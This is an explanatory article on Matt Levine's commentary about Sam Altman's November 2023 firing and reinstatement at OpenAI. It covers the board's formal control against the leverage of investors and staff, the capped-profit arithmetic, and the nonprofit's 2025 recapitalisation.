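# Matt Levine on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI and whether "the money won"

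## How did Altman lose his job and get it back in five days?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of the following Tuesday the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him were giving up their seats. The board governed OpenAI, Inc., a charity with full legal authority over the business. Matt Levine, a financial columnist, used the episode to ask how much that authority matters when investors hold the money and the staff can leave.

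Levine writes Money Stuff, a Bloomberg Opinion finance column and newsletter that had about 500,000 readers in 2025, according to Harvard Magazine's *Matt Levine's Bloomberg Finance Column Makes Money Funny*. Before becoming a journalist, he had a stint as a mergers lawyer at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and spent four years at Goldman Sachs selling equity derivatives to companies. He told the magazine that he fell in love with contract law as a student, and the column reflects that interest. He takes a handful of the day's financial stories, asks who is entitled to what, and often plays out the dispute as an invented conversation. He also returns to a subject many times as it develops, as he did with OpenAI.

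### A charity on top of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. As a charity, it has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its stated purposes. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to developing artificial intelligence so that the "resulting technology will benefit the public". *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) puts this clause at the centre of its legal account of the affair.

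By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, far more than they could expect from donors. So they set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that would employ most of the staff and take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. An investor in the first round could receive at most 100 times the original stake, so $10 million could become $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.

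A cap that high would take effect only if the company became enormously valuable, but other terms mattered sooner. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the subsidiary's obligation to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of mission, came first, even if that cost them some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

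By 2023, the group had added more layers. According to Aprill and her co-authors, the nonprofit controlled a general partner, which ran a limited partnership in which employees and outside investors held interests. That partnership was the majority owner of another company, and Microsoft was the minority owner. For most purposes, one can treat the entities below the nonprofit as a single for-profit subsidiary, because the same board controlled every layer. In its operating agreement, the company Microsoft invested in advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

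Microsoft had invested or promised about $13 billion on these terms, but it had no seat on the board. Unlike shareholders of an ordinary company, it also could not vote the directors out, as Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. It did own the data centres on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. The venture capital firms, including Khosla Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, had no seats either. In *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, Mathews (2023) reviewed investment materials from earlier that year and found nothing resembling a "key man" clause, which usually protects investors who are betting on a particular executive.

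Formal control, meaning the legal right to appoint and remove managers and to decide what the company does, therefore belonged to six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the chairman of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three more directors had stepped down earlier in 2023, and the remaining six had failed to agree on replacements, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*. Because those seats were empty, Sutskever and the three outsiders had a majority with four votes, which would not have been enough on a board of nine.

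### The firing and the first weekend

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, one of OpenAI's co-founders asked Altman by text to join a video call the next day, according to a timeline in Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023). The board also arranged for Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to replace him.

The directors announced the firing at about 12:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in the statement was that a board review had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job. The directors gave no example, later said there had been no "malfeasance", and never published a detailed account during the crisis. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job at the company. He resigned that evening.

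Almost nobody outside OpenAI had any warning. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the decision about a minute before the public did, and the venture investors seem to have found out with everyone else. Platformer's sources said the directors deliberately moved quickly because they expected Altman to muster enormous resources against them if he found out in time. Nadella responded calmly in public, saying that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and remained committed to Murati and her team.

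The investors started pushing for Altman's return almost at once. Tiger Global and Sequoia negotiated behind the scenes over the weekend, and Thrive Capital, another venture firm with a large stake, led the wider effort. On Saturday, reporters heard that Altman was considering starting a company with colleagues who had left, and that the board was considering asking him back.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, wearing a guest badge. Murati and other executives were pressing the board to reinstate him. According to a timeline from the Colorado broadcaster KRDO, Nadella reportedly mediated, and the directors had until 5 p.m. to accept terms that included reinstating Altman and giving Microsoft a board seat. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati, who had been interim chief executive for one weekend, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming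 site Twitch.

Nadella answered within hours. He announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, in a post that Microsoft reproduced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023). He added that he looked forward to working with Shear. In a television interview on Monday, he invited anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI to come to Microsoft and said he would support Altman at either company. He told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad", and he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance.

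### The employee letter

By then the staff had written to the board. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed their letter in full on Monday 20 November. The signatories said the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, and had negotiated in bad faith with the company's leadership team. They demanded that all the current directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Hurd, a former congressman, was one of three directors who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.

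The signatories hedged their threat slightly, writing that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman's new team at Microsoft, but two sentences later they said they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their terms. They also said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for every OpenAI employee.

In their letter, the staff also claimed that the directors had privately told OpenAI's senior executives that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission". This account came from one side of a bitter negotiation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that a company spokesperson confirmed the board had received the letter, but that does not establish whether anyone used those words or in what context.

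Published counts of the signatures differ because the number rose all day. About 500 people had signed on the morning of Monday 20 November, and more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Sutskever signed too, though he had voted to fire Altman three days earlier and still sat on the board. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the decision.

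That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who were holding out on Monday night. A person with direct knowledge of their talks with the staff told the Financial Times that the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Rival companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers (Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match their salaries), and some customers were enquiring with competitors such as Anthropic and Cohere.

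The investors were now considering lawsuits. A person told the newspaper that one might come the next day but did not specify what form it would take. As Beltran (2023) explained in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, the investors might have backed a new start-up if Altman had founded one, but they could not invest in a research team inside Microsoft. The venture firms worried that their stakes in OpenAI could become worthless if he and the staff went there.

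### The terms of Altman's return

Talks resumed on Tuesday 21 November, and that night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. It was already Wednesday on the US east coast, so some accounts date the return to the 22nd. Altman would be chief executive again, and Brockman would also return. The new "initial board" would consist of Taylor as chairman, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever would leave the board.

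Altman returned without getting everything he had asked for. His side had at first wanted every director to resign, Platformer reported, and he had sought a board seat. The departing directors refused him the seat, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Confino cited in *Larry Summers … just joined OpenAI's board* (2023). Neither Altman nor Brockman was on the initial new board, although both had been directors until the Friday before. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, would help choose up to six more members. The outgoing directors had some say over the new appointments, and they also obtained a promise of an independent investigation into what led to the firing.

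Much of the detail about these concessions came from people close to the old board, who had reason to present the deal as more than a surrender. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), for example, relied on a source familiar with the outgoing directors' thinking to report that they had kept one seat. But the main terms were public and easy to compare with the demands in the employee letter. The staff had asked for the whole board to leave, and one director stayed. They had suggested two replacements and got one, Taylor, whom the old board had talked to about a seat before the crisis. Summers had advised Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm with a stake in OpenAI, since 2011.

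Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangements in messages to staff on 29 November. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost any employees, so nobody found out how many of the 747 would have quit. On 8 December Taylor announced that he and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the promised review, which it finished in March 2024.

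### The share sale

A planned sale of employee shares also depended on how the crisis ended. Before the firing, OpenAI's employees had been weeks away from selling some of their shares through a tender offer, in which investors offer to buy existing shares at a set price. Because OpenAI was private, employees could not sell on a stock exchange, and the tender offer gave them a way to turn shares into cash. The money would go to the sellers, not to OpenAI.

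Thrive Capital was leading this tender offer. The price valued OpenAI at $86 billion, up from $29 billion in April 2023, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*. If OpenAI issued no new shares in between, a holding worth $1 million at the tender price would have been worth about $340,000 in April.

The sale had not closed when the board fired Altman. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that it was in its final stages and could close as soon as December. Fortune (2023) noted on 20 November that the investors had not yet wired the money, and called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back.

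The Information reported that the share sale was back on track almost immediately after Altman returned, with Thrive's group ready to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, from employees and other holders. By 1 December OpenAI had given its staff an extra month to decide whether to take part, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023).

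## Why did Levine think a board with full legal control could lose?

Levine wrote two columns about the firing. "Who Controls OpenAI?" appeared on Monday 20 November 2023, while the staff were signing their letter, and the second appeared on Tuesday, before that night's agreement. He accepted that the directors were legally entitled to fire Altman and could go on running OpenAI without him, but he thought they might lose anyway.

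### Votes and money

Levine's main argument on Monday was that the board "has all the governance rights, and the investors have none", but the investors "have the money". Aspan (2023) quoted this the next day in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*. Levine wrote that the directors could keep control of the relevant legal entities forever, but he asked what the point would be if everyone had quit to join Altman at Microsoft.

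Voting power and economic interests were almost completely separate at OpenAI. Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company, other investors and employees owned another 49%, and the nonprofit owned 2%, according to Semafor figures repeated in Tong, Hu and Godoy's Reuters article, *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*. In an ordinary company, the owners of the other 98% could have replaced the directors.

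OpenAI's investors could only decline to help, but that matters a good deal to a company that needs more money and computing power than it has. Aspan compared the investors to the rich donors who were threatening that autumn to stop giving to American universities, and who had leverage because the universities wanted their next gift. She thought it remarkable that OpenAI's board had got as far as firing Altman.

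Levine also made the point by following OpenAI's own diagram of its corporate structure with a "slightly annotated" version. A reader commenting on Kottke's blog said that the annotation made "the actual relationship clear". John Gruber (2023), a technology blogger who had been asking all week who really controlled OpenAI, called it the funniest take because it was true. OpenAI's diagram accurately showed who could appoint whom. The joke was that predicting the outcome also required knowing other things, such as who was paying for the computers.

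In the same column, Levine imagined how the story would go if the documents settled everything. In the ending, quoted by Willison (2023), the investors wail but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to these terms. The board and its new chief executive write them a cheque for their capped return, say "bye", and go back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. A well-governed superintelligence then solves all of humanity's problems, nobody needs any Microsoft products, and capitalism ends.

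The hypothetical is fairly sound legally, but it is absurd in practice. To pay investors their full capped return and say "bye", the board would need enormous profits and the ability to manage without those investors afterwards. A company that had already built a superintelligence might have both. But in November 2023 OpenAI still depended on Microsoft's data centres, so the directors were trying to act independently of investors well before the company could manage without them.

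### A charity whose staff like the work too much

On Tuesday Levine turned from the investors to the employees. Under the heading *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, he proposed ignoring the $86 billion start-up for a moment and thinking of OpenAI, Inc. as an ordinary charity. He admitted that this was "arguably a silly way to look at the situation", because nobody had really thought of OpenAI as a nonprofit for several years.

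In Levine's model, a charity's staff answer to the board, and the board answers to no one, except perhaps the directors' own consciences. The directors can care only about the mission, but the staff also have to care about their jobs, because they have rent and student loans to pay. This is so even though one might expect the staff to care more about the mission. They work on it all day, while the directors have other jobs and attend occasional meetings.

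Levine gave the example of a charity for the homeless that could spend an extra dollar on food or on salaries. The staff might choose salaries, though he didn't claim they always would, and part of the board's role is to manage that risk. Economists call this an agency cost, the loss that arises when people hired to pursue someone else's goal pursue their own.

OpenAI's problem went beyond pay. Levine summarised its mission as building AI, but "not too much of it, or too quickly, or too commercially". More exactly, OpenAI wanted to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but only if it could do so safely. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. To be first, it had to hire talented, driven people, who would probably be more enthusiastic about AI than the mission called for. People who were very nervous about AGI probably wouldn't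 be the first to build it. So a board in this position hires the enthusiasts and watches them closely.

Levine thought the enthusiasts on staff would reasonably resent the board's interference, even though interfering is more or less a nonprofit board's job. They come in every day to do cutting-edge research, they succeed, and then outsiders who don't do the research tell them to slow down.

OpenAI's employees also had far more to lose than most charity workers. They could earn millions of dollars a year, and they owned equity that they had been about to sell. Levine wrote that if the directors concluded that the mission required them to make that equity worthless and cut off the company's funding, this might be noble, but it would be rough on the staff.

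Levine ended by remarking that a charity is in trouble if all its staff leave, because they do its work, while directors who quit are "pretty replaceable". He made an exception for charities whose directors are also big donors and fundraisers, but OpenAI's directors were not.

One difficulty is that this model assumes the quarrel was about caution. Levine wrote in Monday's column, in a passage Tynan reproduced in *The future of AI is the revenge of Clippy*, that the board "apparently" felt Altman was commercialising products like ChatGPT too aggressively. But the directors themselves had complained only about his candour. Monday's argument holds either way, because a board that fires its chief executive for dishonesty still needs money and staff. Tuesday's argument is weaker if the dispute was about honesty, because the researchers' love of their work then explains much less about why they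 sided with Altman.

Sutskever's vote also fits the model poorly. Levine noted that most, but not all, of those who voted for the firing were outsiders, but he did not explain why an insider had joined them.

### Burning down the building

Levine's response to the letter's claim that the directors had called destroying the company "consistent with the mission" was "Yes!"

Levine reasoned that OpenAI exists to build AGI only if AGI is safe, and that if it turns out not to be, someone should delete the code and burn down the building. He thought that job had to belong to the board, because the staff are there to do the work and "will be too conflicted to destroy it". In his view, a board that would never destroy the company would be giving up the main thing that distinguished it from the board of an ordinary start-up.

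This was a claim about what the mission allows, and Levine avoided saying that the condition had failed in November 2023. He called the directors "outside kibbitzers", people who offer advice from the sidelines. He described the staff as people who "know what they're talking about but also kinda like building AI", and guessed he would bet on them being right over the directors.

He also wrote that destroying OpenAI was unlikely to prevent a rogue AI, because competitors would gleefully hire its staff. This objection holds even if the directors were right about the danger. They might have replied that scattering the team would delay its work, which would be worthwhile if one particular system was frightening enough, but that reply is weak if most of the team could move together to one employer, as Microsoft was offering.

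### Capital, equity and labour

Levine's two columns describe three sources of power, although "They have the money" sounds like a single explanation. Investors could withhold capital, employees owned equity, and employees could take their labour elsewhere.

Microsoft held most of the financial leverage. Fortune (2023) argued on 19 November that Microsoft's hold over OpenAI rested on cash, whereas OpenAI's soaring valuation was "just paper money" based on sales of existing shares. But according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, observers believe that a substantial part of Microsoft's investment consisted of cloud computing credits rather than cash. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

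The venture firms had much less to withhold than Microsoft, because they had bought their shares from employees and OpenAI did not run on their computers. Their interests also differed from Microsoft's. When Nadella offered to hire Altman and Brockman, Fortune (2023) noted that this was shrewd for Microsoft but would leave the other investors "holding the bag".

A lawsuit was not much of a threat either. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Reuters that the investors would have a "weak case", because the law gives companies wide latitude to make decisions that backfire. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut thought employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists did. If owning capital had been enough to win, Thrive and Sequoia should have been in a much stronger position.

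The employees' equity was also money in the ordinary sense. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, later listed employees alongside venture capitalists and Microsoft as investors entitled to a share of future profits. But the equity gave employees only a motive to resist the board, not the means, because it carried no power to choose directors. It even made their threat to resign somewhat less believable, since an employee who cared only about the value of the shares would want Altman back but would not want to carry out a mass resignation that might make them worthless.

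OpenAI's researchers could threaten the board because their labour was hard to replace. Employers pay a lot for such labour, but being hard to replace is not the same as having money. If the researchers had owned no equity, they could still have left for Microsoft, and in Levine's model they would still have had a reason to, because they wanted to continue the research. If they had owned equity but nobody else would hire them, they would have been just as angry but had much less to threaten the board with.

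*Amoral Drift* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold large profit interests and also provide something the company cannot do without. On this account, OpenAI guarded against pressure from shareholders and then gave profit interests to the people who could do it the most damage. The chapter argues that employees paid only a salary would prefer a less risky company, because they would share in the losses but not the gains.

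If so, changing how OpenAI paid people might have helped. The chapter considers tying stock awards to safety targets, but safety is hard to measure, and awards that vest in three years would not restrain someone working on a danger decades away. It also considers special bonds that cost the company more if it abandons its mission, which could raise cash for salaries if enough investors bought them. Levine's model gives a reason to doubt that either would be enough, because his researchers dislike being told to slow down partly because they enjoy the work, and a flat salary would not change that.

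Capital and labour strengthened each other that week. The threat by hundreds of employees to resign together was much more convincing because Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and it had the money and data centres to do so. Microsoft's money therefore played a significant part, largely by giving the staff somewhere to go.

### When does legal control still bind?

Economists had distinguished between the right to decide and effective control over decisions long before OpenAI existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called these formal authority and real authority. In their model a principal, such as a board, can overrule an agent, such as management, but both must spend effort to find out which projects are any good. The principal becomes informed with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite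 project, which is worth B to her. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she accepts the agent's proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

If, for example, E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the principal gets her own choice 20% of the time, the agent's proposal goes through 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act. The principal always has the right to overrule the agent, but she rarely knows enough to use it.

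This is a fairly good description of part-time directors overseeing a technical company in normal times. But it does not explain the five days in November, because in the basic model a principal who decides to overrule her agent gets her way. Aghion and Tirole point out that they can leave out the agent's option to quit, since no decision in that model leaves either side worse off than doing nothing. Quitting matters in a variant where the principal's preferred project may impose a heavy loss on the agent, and the firing was that sort of decision for OpenAI's staff.

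In *The Corporation in Finance*, Rajan argues that an entrepreneur who wants outside finance must eventually make the people in the firm replaceable, including herself, because financiers don't have control rights that will get them repaid until she does. The point seems to apply to a charity's board too. The right to fire someone is worth most when the company can carry on without that person and everyone who would leave too.

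Nonprofit control of a business can work under other conditions. Aspan cited Patagonia and Novo Nordisk, whose earnings fund their affiliated nonprofits. Felix Salmon, writing in Axios, had contrasted this arrangement with OpenAI's. In those cases, the nonprofit and the business both benefit when the business makes money. OpenAI's board, however, might have had to tell its business to make less money while the business was still raising capital from outsiders.

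Even at OpenAI, formal control gave the board some power. The venture investors could not override the board, and nobody could install a new one without the old one's agreement, so Altman's side had to spend days negotiating.

To run OpenAI without Altman, the directors would have needed a supplier of computing power that did not insist on his return, and enough staff willing to stay. Giving the staff a detailed reason for the firing would probably have helped.

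A staff walkout could not have stopped the board from closing OpenAI, and would have helped it do so. If the directors preferred no OpenAI to an unsafe one, the staff's threat to leave should have lost much of its force. But closing the company would not have stopped the research, because Microsoft could have continued it. Windows Central quoted Nadella as saying that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft had the intellectual property rights "to continue the innovation", along with the people, the computing power and the data. OpenAI had promised to keep licences for AGI out of investors' hands, but that promise would not have ended Microsoft's access to the models it could already use. If the board had closed OpenAI, many of the same people would most likely have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where the charity's directors would have had no authority over them.

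## Did Levine conclude that the money had won?

The phrase "the money won" comes from other writers. When OpenAI announced Altman's return, the blogger Jason Kottke wrote "The money won, full steam ahead." Charlie Warzel's article in The Atlantic was headlined "The Money Always Wins", and Aspan's article in Fortune had a similar headline. Aspan also suggested Levine's line about the investors, "But they have the money", as the refrain of a new Gilded Age of billionaire philanthropy. But Levine had written that line on the Monday, before the outcome was known. Once Altman was back, Levine was more cautious about who had won what.

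### Still a nonprofit

In his late November 2023 column *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit*, excerpted by the news digest OODA Loop, Levine asked how much OpenAI should now be worth. Ten days earlier, the planned share sale had valued the company at $86 billion. At one point after that, it was apparently worth zero, because several investors were saying they would write off their shares. Then "another boardroom coup", as Levine called it, brought Altman back.

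One possible answer was that OpenAI was worth less than $86 billion, because investors had found out that its governance could wipe them out. Levine had suggested the previous Tuesday that the lesson might be "don't invest in nonprofits at an $86 billion valuation", and perhaps investors would learn it. Another was that OpenAI was worth more, because the board's powers had existed from the beginning and investors had presumably priced them in, and now that Altman had won, the company would be "less weird and nonprofit-y and afraid of its own shadow".

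To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI would be worth $100 billion with no governance risk, and investors had allowed for a 14% chance that the board would destroy their investment. They would pay $86 billion. If the firing persuaded them that the chance was 30%, they would pay $70 billion. If they thought Altman's victory had cut it to 5%, they would pay $95 billion. The first answer assumes that investors had underestimated the risk, while the second assumes that they had judged it about right and it had since fallen.

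The share sale went ahead at the old price, but the investors had agreed to that price before the firing, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI was worth afterward. Vinod Khosla said the company was "the same or better off" than before and deserved its $86 billion valuation, but he was already an investor. According to GZERO Media, Levine thought no one knew the true value. He accepted that Altman and Microsoft had won for now, but warned that the nonprofit's motives would always make OpenAI a risky investment.

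Levine had good legal grounds for the "still" in his title. The deal had replaced most of the directors without changing their powers, and a majority of the new board could presumably have fired Altman again immediately. Altman was safer because the new directors were less likely to want him gone and had just seen what happened to the last board that tried. Firmer protection would have required changing OpenAI's governing documents.

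### Who would get the profits?

In October 2024, OpenAI had just raised money at a valuation of $157 billion and was planning to become an ordinary for-profit company. It had to decide how many shares to give Microsoft in exchange for Microsoft's complicated claim on OpenAI's profits. Levine worked through that claim in *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), using terms reported by The Wall Street Journal.

The first $194 million of profits would go to earlier investors. Microsoft would get 75% of the next $17.3 billion, and then 49% of further profits up to some limit. Of those further profits, employees would get 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%. Above the limit, all the profits would go to the nonprofit, "somewhat paradoxically" in Levine's words.

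Levine did not know the limit. For illustration he assumed that Microsoft could receive ten times its $13.75 billion investment, or $137.5 billion. It would have collected about $13 billion by the time profits reached $17.5 billion, leaving $124.5 billion to come at 49 cents in the dollar. That takes another $254 billion of profits, so the cap would bind at about $272 billion. If OpenAI's total profits were $157 billion, Microsoft's share would be

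$13 billion + 0.49 × ($157 billion − $17.5 billion) ≈ $81.3 billion,

or 51.8%. The Microsoft figures below are Levine's. Those for the nonprofit follow from the same terms if everyone else's caps bind at the same point as Microsoft's.

| Total lifetime profits | Microsoft receives | Microsoft's share | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.6 billion | 60% | nothing |
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion | 73.5% | nothing |
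| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | 51.8% | about $3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | 13.75% | about $734 billion |

This gave the two sides' bankers strange incentives. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, would want to argue that OpenAI's profits would be fairly modest, since Microsoft would then be entitled to about 75% of them and could ask for 75% of the shares. Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, would want to argue that profits would be astronomical, so Microsoft should be happy with 10%. Levine, who used to work at Goldman, assumed the bank would open its presentation with OpenAI's old warning to investors that it is hard to know what role money will play after AGI.

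He also pointed out that OpenAI didn't have to convert Microsoft's claim. A for-profit company can have an odd profit-sharing arrangement with one investor. But everyone who bought shares later would have to value that arrangement first, which would make the shares harder to sell.

In 2024 the contracts still gave the investors most of the money if OpenAI did moderately well, and the charity most of it if OpenAI did spectacularly well. The investors had got their chief executive back eleven months earlier, but their returns were still capped.

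### What OpenAI changed in 2025

The first plan would have given the investors much more. OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had a say because OpenAI is a Delaware charity and state law makes her the representative of its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and on 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

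Levine wrote about the revised plan the next day in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*. His "dumb simple model" of the structure listed the nonprofit's control separately from the investors' claims on profits, which until recently had all been capped. The announcement left the nonprofit in control and made the investors' claims more normal. His Bloomberg colleague Olson (2025), in *OpenAI Can't Have It Both Ways With the Money*, thought the investors might be the most pleased, because OpenAI also appeared to be dropping its 100-times cap.

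In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta, its lawyers were fairly open about why it wanted the change. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them conventional shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on near-term changes to the structure. Levine had described this power to withhold capital in 2023. It was enough to remove the caps, but the attorneys general stopped OpenAI from also removing the nonprofit's control.

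OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public benefit with the interests of shareholders and of people affected by the company's conduct. Ordinary shares replaced the capped claims. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Microsoft received about 27%, worth around $135 billion, in place of its reported 49% share of profits, as The Decoder noted.

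The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. A tax filing valued the Foundation's whole stake at $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million on hand. The New York Times, which obtained the filing, reported that the stake made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

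### Did the nonprofit sell its best asset too cheaply?

Critics replied that the nonprofit had owned something worth far more. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz used Levine's figure of about $272 billion as the point where the old caps would bind, and compared it with reports that OpenAI was looking to go public at $1 trillion. He also quoted the journalist Garrison Lovely, who had used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion in one scenario. In that scenario, Microsoft would have received less than 1% and the nonprofit nearly everything else. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

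Levine's terms allow a rough check on this if we treat the nonprofit's 26% as a claim on 26% of all future profits and ignore the warrant. Under his assumed cap, the old and new claims are worth the same when total profits are about $360 billion. The nonprofit gains from the exchange if profits are lower (at $157 billion, it gets $41 billion instead of $3 billion) and loses if they are higher (at $1 trillion, it gets $260 billion instead of $734 billion).

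The October 2025 stakes imply that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. If that is treated as the total profit, as Levine did with $157 billion, the nonprofit's old claim comes to about $234 billion, or 47%, against the $130 billion it received. Microsoft comes out almost even, with $135 billion of shares in place of a claim capped at $137.5 billion, and its shares can keep rising. Uncertainty strengthens the critics' case, because the nonprofit's old claim paid a larger proportion of profits the larger they were, so a small chance of an enormous success would have added a lot to its value.

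But the result depends heavily on a cap that Levine guessed. If Microsoft could receive 20 times its money instead of ten, it would not reach the cap until profits were about $552 billion, and the nonprofit's claim on $500 billion would be about $10 billion. On that assumption, the exchange looks extremely generous to the charity. The calculation also leaves out newer investors. Levine thought the money raised in 2024 was probably more like ordinary equity, in which case those investors would have shared some of the profits that the table assigns to the nonprofit. I would not put much weight on any single figure, so the critics' strongest point is probably that the nonprofit gave up most of the profits in exactly the outcomes that OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

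OpenAI replied partly by pointing to the warrant, which it said would give the Foundation more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. The warrant restores some of the upside, but under Levine's cap, the Foundation's old claim would have been worth about 95% of a $5 trillion company. To match that, the warrant would have to more than triple the Foundation's holding.

Taylor's better argument was about timing. He wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and the Foundation announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI risks. Under the old terms, it might have waited decades for a large payment or never received one. Money that comes only after a spectacular success may come too late for a charity that wants to influence how AGI arrives.

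The attorneys general looked at the price. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as a financial adviser, and Bonta's agreement not to object relied on the exchange being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Their scrutiny is a reason to doubt the word "theft", though a price that seems reasonable to an adviser in 2025 could still look very low if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped.

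### The power to choose directors

The Foundation now controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of how much of the company it owns. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. The Foundation's board may choose to give up the Class N shares, but the Foundation must give the Attorney General's office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to the loss of its sole right to appoint directors.

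A committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. On everything else they have to balance the two. That balancing is a real change from the old agreements, which put the mission first on every matter. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an investigative post about the May letter, described that plan as keeping the appearance of nonprofit control while weakening the substance.

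The overlap between the boards is a more practical worry. By October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, and all but two also sat on the company's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that September. So if the Foundation's board voted on whether to remove the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of its members would be voting on their own removal.

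Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's firing complicates that claim, because the nonprofit did use its control then, although the directors gave his lack of candour as their reason and could not make the decision last.

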